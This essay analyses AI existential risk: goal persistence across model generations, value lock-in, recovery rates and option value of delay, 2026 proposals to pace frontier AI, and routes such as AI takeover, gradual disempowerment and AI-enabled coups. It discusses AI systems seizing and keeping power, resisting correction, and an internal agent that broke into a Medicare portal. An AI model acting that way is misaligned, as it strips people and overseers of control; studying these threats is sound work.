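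Having many copies of an AI increases the chance that an aim survives somewhere. If ten separate lines of models each have an independent 12 percent chance of keeping it, there is about a 72 percent chance that at least one will. This calculation applies mainly to models that have escaped or that different organisations develop, because a company that controls all its copies can replace them together. A single surviving line would still have to be powerful enough to threaten everyone else.

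### Stability protects good aims too

The formula for persistence applies equally to good and bad aims. If a model reliably cares about people and each generation has a 1 percent chance of losing that concern, the concern has an 82 percent chance of lasting twenty generations. If the chance of loss is 10 percent, the concern will probably be gone by then.

Supporters and critics of the existential argument can both overlook that goal stability matters for safe AIs as well as dangerous ones. A critic who says that AI goals are too fragile to sustain a long conflict can't also assume that today's well-behaved models will have well-behaved successors. Someone who expects a misaligned AI to keep its goals through every attempt at correction should accept that a well-aligned one might resist corruption just as firmly. Any plan to use trustworthy AI systems to restrain dangerous ones also depends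 on the trustworthy systems staying trustworthy.

Menon and colleagues raise a related concern about making agents more resistant to drift. Agents that easily lose track of their goals are poor at sustained deception. Steadier agents would not have this limitation, and they might also be less willing to accept correction. Greater stability could make an agent more useful for legitimate tasks that take a month, but also more dangerous if its goal were wrong.

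Developers therefore need training that removes bad aims more easily than good ones. Let q be the chance that a misaligned generation has an aligned successor, and r the chance that an aligned generation has a misaligned one. If these chances stay constant, the long-run share of generations that are misaligned is

r/(q + r)

If q is 10 percent and r is 1 percent, about 9 percent of generations will be misaligned. If both are 10 percent, half will be, even though no single episode of misalignment is likely to last long. Raising both to 50 percent would make the episodes much shorter but leave the share at half.

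Frequent change would still make a long plan harder to carry out, because a misaligned system's successor would often abandon it. But it would also give more generations an opportunity to do harm quickly. If the starting model is aligned, the chance that at least one of the next twenty generations is misaligned is 18 percent when r is 1 percent and 88 percent when r is 10 percent. If a single misaligned generation had enough power to cause extinction, its goals would not need to persist into the next generation.

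## What would make the loss permanent?

An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so any argument for existential risk has to include a reason why nobody could ever repair the damage. Rapid capability growth and stable goals could help cause such a catastrophe, but an argument might not need rapid growth if it included a slower route to the same outcome.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who argues that a danger could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence for one step in the predicted sequence does not support the next. Other kinds of permanent loss need different explanations.

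### Extinction, collapse, lost control and locked-in rule

Extinction is permanent by definition, but it is hard to cause because people live on every continent and on remote islands. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000, and a pathogen spreads less easily as survivors scatter. The argument for extinction therefore usually depends on an AI that keeps searching for survivors or makes the environment uninhabitable. Either would require a great deal of machinery that runs without human workers. The only political requirement is that governments fail to stop it in time.

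In a collapse without recovery, people survive but can't rebuild. The Sienickis point out that recovery doesn't have to bring back today's institutions or technology, only enough capacity for a viable human future. So something essential would have to be permanently missing, such as fertile land or a population large enough to support specialists. If survivors avoided dying out, they would have many thousands of years to try again, and people invented farming independently in several parts of the world. Permanent collapse therefore seems to require a lasting obstacle, which a one-off disaster may not leave.

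For people to lose control permanently, AI systems would have to hold the power stations, chip factories and weapons, and run them without workers who could go on strike. According to the Sienickis, delegating decisions to AI is not enough, because people may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. People would have to lose all three and never regain them, whether the loss came suddenly or gradually.

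Finally, a set of values or a form of rule could become locked in, even with some humans in charge. *What is lock in* compares several definitions, including Lukas Finnveden's, which counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Ord instead treats lasting bad regimes as types of existential catastrophe. One type is a "desired dystopia", which people want although it falls far short of what they could have achieved. It would be unusually hard to escape because nobody living in it would see a reason to try.

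### Could AI keep a political order in place?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible for institutions to preserve and pursue a detailed set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. This claim does not address how likely such institutions are.

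The first step is exact copying. The meaning of a written constitution changes as its judges and readers change, but an AI system that has learned how the founders would apply it can be stored as a file. Later officials, who might also be AI systems, could consult the copy about new cases.

Error correction then protects the file. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given place between one check and the next. If the institution keeps three copies and always restores the majority version, an error survives only if two copies go wrong in the same place. The chance of that is about 3 in a million, and with five copies it falls to about 1 in 100 million. Storing the copies far apart would also keep a single fire or flood from destroying them all.

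The third step is to remove death and succession as threats to the regime. Human rulers grow old, and their heirs want different things. An AI official could serve indefinitely or be replaced by an exact copy. AI could also do the work of soldiers, police and tax collectors, so the regime would no longer depend on people who might refuse to obey.

These steps avoid one difficulty with goal stability, which is that training passes values on unreliably. An institution that only copies existing systems doesn't have to train anything. But the argument assumes that the institution is already strong enough to defeat any challenger, which is much of what Carlsmith's fifth premise has to establish.

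### What could bring it down?

Past tyrannies and disasters have mostly ended. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years, though its leaders had promised a thousand. The Soviet system lasted from 1917 to 1991. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and the population recovered in about two centuries. But the Egyptian monarchy lasted about 3,000 years, though with interruptions and a great deal of change.

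How those regimes ended matters more than how many did. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and the Soviet system fell after its leaders began to reform it and many people stopped obeying. A world regime run by AI would face no foreign armies, and its officials might not age or change their minds. History is therefore weak evidence that such a regime would fall, although it is good evidence about regimes that still depend on people.

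Competition among AI systems is more likely to end lock-in. If several systems hold power, a rival that keeps developing better technology might overtake any system that freezes its values. But people do not regain control just because one AI regime replaces another. If regimes fall at a rate of 2 percent a year and only one in ten is followed by human rule, the chance that people regain control is 0.2 percent a year, and the average wait is 500 years.

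Internal drift could also weaken a locked-in order. Majority voting among copies corrects independent errors but not a flaw they all share. An uncorrupted file doesn't guarantee good judgement about situations its makers never imagined. Officials could also start to ignore the stored values, and the institution would need a way to discipline them. Finnveden and his co-authors have a reasonable answer to ordinary decay, but it is less certain that their answer to an intelligent insider would work.

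Outside shocks, such as a huge volcanic eruption, are the least helpful. If a shock large enough to end the regime came once every 10,000 years on average, the recovery rate would be above zero, but only 0.01 percent a year, and the shock might also kill the people living under the regime.

### What if nobody knows the recovery rate?

Suppose a bad state of the world costs D a year and has a constant recovery rate ρ, so that the chance it lasts more than t years is e^(−ρt). If people discount future losses at a rate δ, the expected present cost is the sum over all future years:

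∫ D × e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt) dt = D/(ρ + δ)

The table gives this cost as a multiple of one year's loss, D. In the last row, every recovery rate between 0 and 10 percent a year is equally likely.

| Recovery rate | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.5% a year | 18 | 67 | 167 |
| Zero | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Unknown, 0 to 10% | 11 | 24 | 46 |

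A loss that never ends is only twice as bad as one with a recovery rate of 5 percent if the discount rate is 5 percent, but about 50 times as bad if the discount rate is 0.1 percent.

The unknown rate has a larger effect on how long the loss might last. Its average is 5 percent, but averaging over all the possible rates gives a chance of lasting more than t years of

(1 − e^(−0.1t))/(0.1t)

| Loss lasts more than | Rate known to be 5% | Rate unknown, 0 to 10% |
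|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 61% | 63% |
| 50 years | 8% | 20% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 10% |
| 200 years | 1 in 22,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 2 in 10^22 | 1% |

Uncertainty about the recovery rate gives the second distribution a fat tail, much as uncertainty about the spread gave Weitzman's forecasts one. The longest losses come almost entirely from the lowest recovery rates. Without discounting, the expected total loss is infinite, but it grows slowly as the discount rate approaches zero. Each tenfold cut in the rate adds only about 23 years' worth of loss.

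These figures are illustrative, and the 1 percent at 1,000 years comes almost directly from the starting assumption of a 1 percent chance that the recovery rate is below 0.1 percent a year. If we instead assume that the lowest rates are less likely, with a probability density that rises in proportion to ρ, the figure drops to 0.02 percent, which is still far higher than 2 in 10^22.

Under either assumption, the chance that the loss lasts forever is zero. The loss can be permanent only if there is a real chance that ρ is exactly zero, as it is after extinction, or if the recovery rate falls over time as a regime entrenches itself. If the rate starts at 5 percent a year and halves every ten years, there is a 49 percent chance that recovery never comes. Early resistance is then worth far more than waiting, because there is a 42 percent chance that recovery comes in the first twenty years and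 only about a 10 percent chance that it comes later.

### What evidence could rule out rates near zero?

If people could rule out recovery rates below 1 percent a year, the chance of a loss lasting more than 1,000 years would fall from 1 percent to about 1 in 2 million. If they could rule out only rates below 0.1 percent a year, it would fall to 0.4 percent.

History could supply such evidence if the cases were comparable. Suppose twenty past regimes shared one unknown recovery rate and all ended, after an average of 50 years. Someone who began with the uniform belief would then put the chance that a similar regime lasts more than 1,000 years at about 1 in 2 million. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that an AI regime is too different for history to be any guide, the figure rises to about 1 in 1,000. Collecting more historical cases would hardly change this second figure.

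Evidence about the causes of recovery would be more useful. It would be reassuring to find that advanced AI systems will long depend on human workers for electricity and chips, that several independent powers can inspect and disable one another's systems, or that shutdown methods still work when a capable system tries to defeat them. For collapse, it would be reassuring to find that scattered communities could keep producing food and passing on technical knowledge. Each finding would show that a particular kind of recovery remains possible, at least while those conditions last.

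### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how irreversibility should affect decisions under uncertainty. An owner who builds on a wild valley can't restore it if people later turn out to value the wild valley more, but waiting a year still leaves the owner free to build. Waiting therefore has an extra value, now usually called option value, because the owner can use what people learn in the meantime.

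Suppose a new AI system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, with benefits worth 100, and a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 500. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. If a year of testing would reveal which case is true but reduce the benefits to 95, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. If people could undo a mistake, limiting the total loss to 50, deploying now would be worth 85, and waiting would gain almost nothing.

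In this example, waiting is worthwhile if the tests catch more than 9 percent of unsafe systems. If they catch none, waiting only reduces the benefits.

Pindyck identifies two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy, with opposite implications. Greenhouse gases leave the air so slowly that some of the damage lasts, which favours cutting emissions early. But money spent on insulating homes or making cars more efficient can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting.

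With AI, both going ahead and delaying can cause permanent losses. People may be unable to recall a dangerous system once it has spread, which favours delay. The main permanent loss from delay is the benefits people miss in the meantime, especially cures that arrive too late for them. Delay would also leave people exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics, that good AI might have reduced.

### How long is it worth waiting?

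Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the harm of delay to people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If success cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. An immediate launch would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

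Bostrom then allows the risk to fall over time as safety research advances. With a life expectancy of 40 years, the average person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a one-year delay. On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile for moderate risks only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Safety research must therefore remove about a tenth of the risk in a year if the risk starts at 20 percent, and nearly half if it starts at 5 percent.

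In Bostrom's results, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but real progress, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if progress is negligible. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

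These results give no weight to later generations. Bostrom notes that someone who counts those generations could favour even very long delays that reduced existential risk. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible one. A reader there worried that people would nevertheless quote the paper as a general argument for speed.

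### The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. His outline for legislation, published on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit the speed of AI's self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

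The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will begin with 14 days as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this period could grow. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

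These waits have option value only if people learn something during them and can act on it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to document what its agent had done. A 14-day wait would have ended long before then, and a 60-day wait only just after. Staff deliberately testing a new model might find problems much sooner, but two weeks is very little time to find, understand and repair a fault.

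In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer to slow down hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, delaying each by 14 days would gain 84 days, assuming no progress during the delays. Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days per generation would gain 12 to 18 months on the same assumptions. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome, or preferably abandon the project, whatever its competitors do.

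Amodei thinks stopping AI development entirely is both infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. He also argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, because developers' choices can change it.

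The disagreement is partly about what one company's restraint would achieve. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only Anthropic stopped, the direct delay would be no longer than its lead, and a less careful company might then take the lead. Häggström's side wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, so much of its case depends on whether stopping would persuade rivals or governments to follow, which nobody has tested.

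Other critics object to the plan's effects on competition. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but companies that make many small custom models cannot. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would largely meet this objection, though safety advocates also worry about small downloadable models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning. His point supports giving the decision to a public agency, as Amodei's plan partly does.

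OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal on the same day as Amodei. VandeHei and Allen describe it as shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. The length of the wait would then depend on evidence, which fits the option-value reasoning better than a fixed number of days. However, this approach needs tests that reliably show when a safeguard is good enough. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The main laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but by early December there were no new laws.

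## Can the risk be existential if one of the three premises fails?

The argument for existential risk can still hold without rapid capability growth or stable AI goals if something else fills the same role. Many moderately capable systems, or people who use AI deliberately, might take the place of a single superintelligence. If AI goals don't last, human ambition or market competition could take their place.

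The risk cannot be existential without irreversibility, which is part of the definition. Irreversibility also greatly increases the loss. Suppose humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years. A tyranny that falls after a thousand years would take up 0.1 percent of that time, while one that never falls would take up nearly all of it.

### An AI system that takes power for its own ends

Carlsmith describes this route, and AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also includes it. It relies most heavily on all three premises, but the AI need not be superintelligent. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) considers "supernumerosity", in which millions of human-level AI systems run large parts of the economy and control weapons. People would first have to give the systems that control, and the systems would then have to work together, or at least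 fail in the same direction.

The system must keep its aim until it has secured control. If people survive, the system or its successors must also continue refusing to return power.

The weakest step is from conflicting goals to destruction. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) argues that Cappelen and his co-authors do not show that powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often have conflicting goals but rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that countries deter one another because their strengths are comparable, and that humans may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. This reply is good if the AI is superintelligent, but much weaker if it is instead millions of human-level systems, because people might be able to deter those.

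They also point out that AI systems may face hostile conditions. If people constantly delete and replace the systems and take what they produce, the systems have more reason to seek power. A system indifferent to people might be safe, but developers would have little use for it and would build others.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Ideas need human followers, so those that destroy their followers tend to disappear.

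If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' cooperation. Companies that keep people in charge may lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Problems in one area can spread to the others, as when companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

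Some remedies would only move the problem. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely on payments from a government that no longer depends on them.

On this route, AI capabilities can grow slowly, but they have to grow until AI can outcompete people at almost everything. No particular AI goal has to last, because competition would still push people out even if each new generation of systems had different aims.

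Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of economic and political influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, while Cappelen and colleagues would not count it as existential if people kept enough freedom in their personal lives. They disagree about how much self-government is worth, so better forecasts would not settle the question.

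The weakest step is the assumption that people won't stop the process in time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. The formula for feedback gain shows how much this omission could matter. If each loss of influence causes a further loss 0.9 times as large, an initial loss of one unit grows to a total of ten. If resistance prevents a third of each further loss, the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the total is 2.5.

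But resistance may become harder as the process continues. Strikes have little effect on companies without workers, and a government with automated police has less to fear from protests. People would therefore have to act while institutions still needed them. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could provoke major social upheaval before it arrives, which he calls a social singularity. Such upheaval would make a smooth decline less likely, but it wouldn't guarantee that people kept control, because violent conflict could also give governments a reason to automate faster.

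### A small group that seizes lasting power

Rulers have always needed other people to enforce their orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government can't antagonise its soldiers and police too much, and that individual officers can refuse to obey. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both checks.

Suppose a coup fails if any participant refuses to help, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing. A coup that needs 1,000 participants has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of success, while one that needs 50 has about a 60 percent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, since real participants influence one another, but replacing people with obedient machines could be dangerous because it leaves fewer people who might refuse.

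The AI systems on this route don't need bad goals of their own, because they only have to do what the group wants. Better methods for making AI follow its operator's instructions could therefore help the group. The group's AI must be capable enough to replace the people who might refuse orders, and far enough ahead of rivals' AI for the group to defeat those rivals. The lasting aims are those of the human rulers, who would also need reliable successors or a way to lock in their values for those aims to outlive them.

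The weakest step is the one from seizing one country to ruling the world permanently. Other countries would have armies and AI systems of their own, and members of the group might turn on one another. A dictatorship that covered one continent for a century would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

A ban on more powerful AI could help such a group keep control. Cappelen and colleagues include among the ways humanity survives that leaders might ban further development because new systems threaten a status quo that favours them. But if those leaders' rule became permanent and worldwide, and left everyone else without a say, the ban would have helped cause an existential catastrophe while preventing a different one.

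### AI-assisted biological attack

Swoboda and colleagues treat biological weapons as a risk of misuse or accident, separate from the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals. AI could enable more people to attempt an attack, and it could make a successful attack more harmful.

If ten times as many groups could attempt an attack, and each was as likely to try as before, there would be about ten times as many attempts. But the chance that any one attack caused extinction would be no higher. The existential argument therefore depends much more on how severe attacks could be than on how many there are. Anyone making it has to explain why isolation, medical treatment, natural immunity and public health measures would all fail everywhere.

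This route requires the least from AI. A human attacker supplies the intention, so the AI doesn't need a lasting goal, and it needs to be useful in only one field. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can cause severe harm with AI that has little autonomy.

The weakest step is from mass death to extinction or permanent collapse, since nothing directs a disease toward the people it has missed. An attack would be more likely to have permanent effects if an AI system or a human group used it as part of a larger attempt to take power, but the argument would then also need the premises for a takeover.

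An estimate of AI risk should also count only the danger that AI adds. If the chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1 percent without AI and is 1.5 percent with it, AI adds half a percentage point.

The table compares the four routes.

| Route | Capability growth | Goal stability | Irreversibility | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes power | Superhuman AI, or very many human-level systems | The AI's aim must last until it secures control | Extinction, or AI rule that people can't end | From conflicting goals to destruction |
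| Gradual disempowerment | Can be slow, but AI must outcompete people at almost everything | Competition takes its place | People lose every means of regaining influence | People fail to respond in time |
| A small group seizes power | AI can replace enforcers and defeat rivals | Human ambition takes its place, with a plan for succession | Worldwide rule that never ends | From one country to the whole world |
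| Biological attack | Substantial help in one field | Human intention takes its place | Extinction, or collapse without recovery | From mass death to no recovery |

### Do many smaller harms add up to an existential one?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, that causes extinction or an irreversible decline. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient, until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

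Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media and constant surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions and each other. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots spread, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

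Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere.

This explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would last. Covid-19 is a poor example of a lasting collapse, because the world's economies recovered. Survivors could repair power grids and, over generations, rebuild trust.

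A collapse might also damage the data centres and factories that AI needs, and make human labour essential again. Gradual disempowerment could be harder to recover from, because that equipment would keep running and people would be unnecessary, even though it would look much less like a disaster. Kasirzadeh's scenario seems more likely to end in a global catastrophe than an existential one, unless the wars that follow cause extinction.

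Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. For decades before 2008, banks reduced their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. In the same way, society might become steadily more fragile without an accident serious enough to serve as a warning. She recommends testing whole systems under stress, as central banks now do.

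Vredenburgh adds that a halt in AI progress would not remove this kind of risk, because existing systems could continue to spread. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their analysis already allows for this, since if AI at its current level could cause extinction over several centuries, it is already powerful enough to threaten humanity. Their reply is consistent, but it means that a halt in AI progress would not be enough to show that humanity is safe.

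### What if AI is a normal technology?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the entire view of AI behind these routes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They object to treating AI as a separate species or a potentially superintelligent being, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

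They argue, in part, that invention, product development and adoption happen at different speeds. A laboratory may produce a remarkable system long before companies and governments know how to use it well. They have to retrain staff, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The survey in which nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment fits this view.

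Slow adoption would give people time to see problems in a few places before they appeared everywhere. People could, for example, keep human officials in important roles or change the tax system before most workers lost their jobs. A misaligned system would also have fewer machines and institutions to use against people.

For the dangers that remain, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. An important advantage over prevention is that nobody has to predict which disaster will happen. Good disease surveillance, for example, would help after a natural outbreak as well as an attack. Resilience also makes recovery more likely, which weakens the premise of irreversibility, the only one that every route requires.

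This is a strong case against a rapid collapse caused by widespread use of AI. But slow adoption gives much less protection against a small group, a biological attacker or a system inside one laboratory, because none of them depends on the rest of the economy adopting AI. For example, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was one that OpenAI was running internally. Resilience also helps less with disempowerment than with an attack, because people may have lost control of the institutions that would have to organise the recovery.

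Some critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate large parts of many occupations, which would be highly abnormal even if it happened slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment.

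Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warn that readers who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. For the same reason, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute that view by themselves. Evidence that organisations are handing important decisions to AI as quickly as the models improve would count against it.

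The objection about automation is harder to answer, because if AI eventually does most work, slow adoption only delays people's loss of economic importance. The delay helps them only if they use it to keep some other source of power.

The authors planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, written a year after the essay appeared, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

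### How could humanity survive powerful AI?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the usual burden of proof. Instead of asking how AI could destroy humanity, they ask how humanity could survive for the next few thousand years. They identify four main possibilities:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- *Cultural plateau.* People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
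- *Alignment.* Powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight.* People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason.

Humanity needs only one of the four safeguards to succeed. If each has a 50 percent chance of success when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is 0.01 percent. An optimist therefore doesn't have to be certain that any single safeguard will work.

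Cappelen and colleagues, however, think each possibility faces serious difficulties. Money and talent continue to improve AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would have to hold in every country for thousands of years, even though each country could gain by breaking it. Existing alignment methods are unreliable, and oversight depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail.

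Even small failure rates add up over such a long period. A 0.1 percent chance of destruction each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a thousand years. But this assumes the yearly risk never falls. If it started at 1 percent and halved every twenty years, the total risk would be only about 25 percent, however long humanity lasted. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so steadily, because new capabilities may repeatedly get ahead of safety measures.

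Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible ways to bring about a ban. It would have to be large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to prevent by adjusting the system. The Medicare breach was clearly caused by AI but met neither of the other conditions, and it led to a new regulator, not a ban. A safety measure that prevents a serious accident might leave people less willing to stop development before a worse one. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately allowed accidents for this reason would use the victims as a means to an end. Cappelen and colleagues say they support using accidents that happen, not causing them.

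Leonard Dung, another respondent, proposes a fifth possibility, in which trustworthy AI systems restrain dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept it. If half the powerful systems were aligned and the two sides bargained peacefully, people might keep about half the available resources. That would be better than an even chance of keeping everything or dying out. But the systems might fight instead, and the dangerous ones might be able to destroy humanity even if aligned systems opposed them.

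Dung also argues that any list of this kind overestimates the risk, because humanity could survive in some way that isn't on it. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that the error is large. Their calculation leaves out recovery, for example. All four safeguards could fail and AI could take control, but people might regain control a century later.

The safeguards also protect against different dangers. AI that faithfully follows its owner's instructions would prevent a takeover by AI but might help a small group seize power. It also would not stop competition from pushing people out of the economy, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say aligning individual systems is not enough. Oversight can protect people from an AI system but leave them exposed to whoever controls the oversight. A ban could reduce all four dangers, but only if it covered weaker systems that could still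 help a human attacker or gradually replace human workers.

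## How far does the estimate move when each premise moves?

In April 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The six figures multiply to about 5 percent. The last column of the table shows what the estimate would be if one premise were certain and the other five kept his figures.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Main reason for doubt | Total if the premise were certain |
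|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build the systems by 2070 | 65% | AI may progress too slowly | 7.9% |
| 2. Incentives to build them are strong | 80% | Specialised tools that don't plan may do most jobs | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | Training and testing may remove most unwanted power-seeking | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | Earlier warnings may prompt a response | 7.9% |
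| 5. Nearly everyone loses power permanently | 40% | Very costly damage is still far from total defeat | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future that follows might still be valuable | 5.4% |

He described the numbers as unstable and offered them mainly so that people could say where they disagreed. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. His May 2022 note, which raised the total to more than 10 percent, gives no new figures for the individual premises. Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report. The median total among those who estimated the premises was about 9 percent, but their answers varied enormously.

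Treating premises 1 and 2 as certain roughly doubles the total, to 9.9 percent (the product of the other four probabilities), even if no one becomes more pessimistic about alignment. This change is natural in late 2026, because AI agents already carry out long plans, speed up research and break into computers.

### Which premise matters most?

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total, whether that probability started at 95 percent or 40 percent. The importance of each premise therefore depends on how far its probability could reasonably move. A premise that could be anywhere from 5 to 80 percent can change the total sixteenfold.

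The next table uses illustrative ranges. Each row changes one premise and keeps Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the rest.

| Premise | Illustrative range | Resulting total | High total divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65–100% | 5.1–7.9% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80–100% | 5.1–6.4% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 10–80% | 1.3–10.3% | 8 |
| 4 | 40–90% | 3.2–7.1% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5–80% | 0.6–10.3% | 16 |
| 6 | 50–100% | 2.7–5.4% | 2 |
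| All six together | | 0.05–58% | About 1,100 |

Premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of 128. Research on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether a serious failure would become permanent would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The ranges are judgements, and anyone who rejects premise 6 on moral grounds can bring the total to zero without disputing any of the predictions.

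Carlsmith tried something similar and got totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Premise 5 has such a wide range partly because it combines several questions. Its 40 percent could be an 80 percent chance that AI systems gain control multiplied by a 50 percent chance that people never regain it. If the second probability is 25 percent instead, premise 5 falls to 20 percent and the total to 2.6 percent. The second probability depends partly on goal stability.

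### Why the median is lower than the mean

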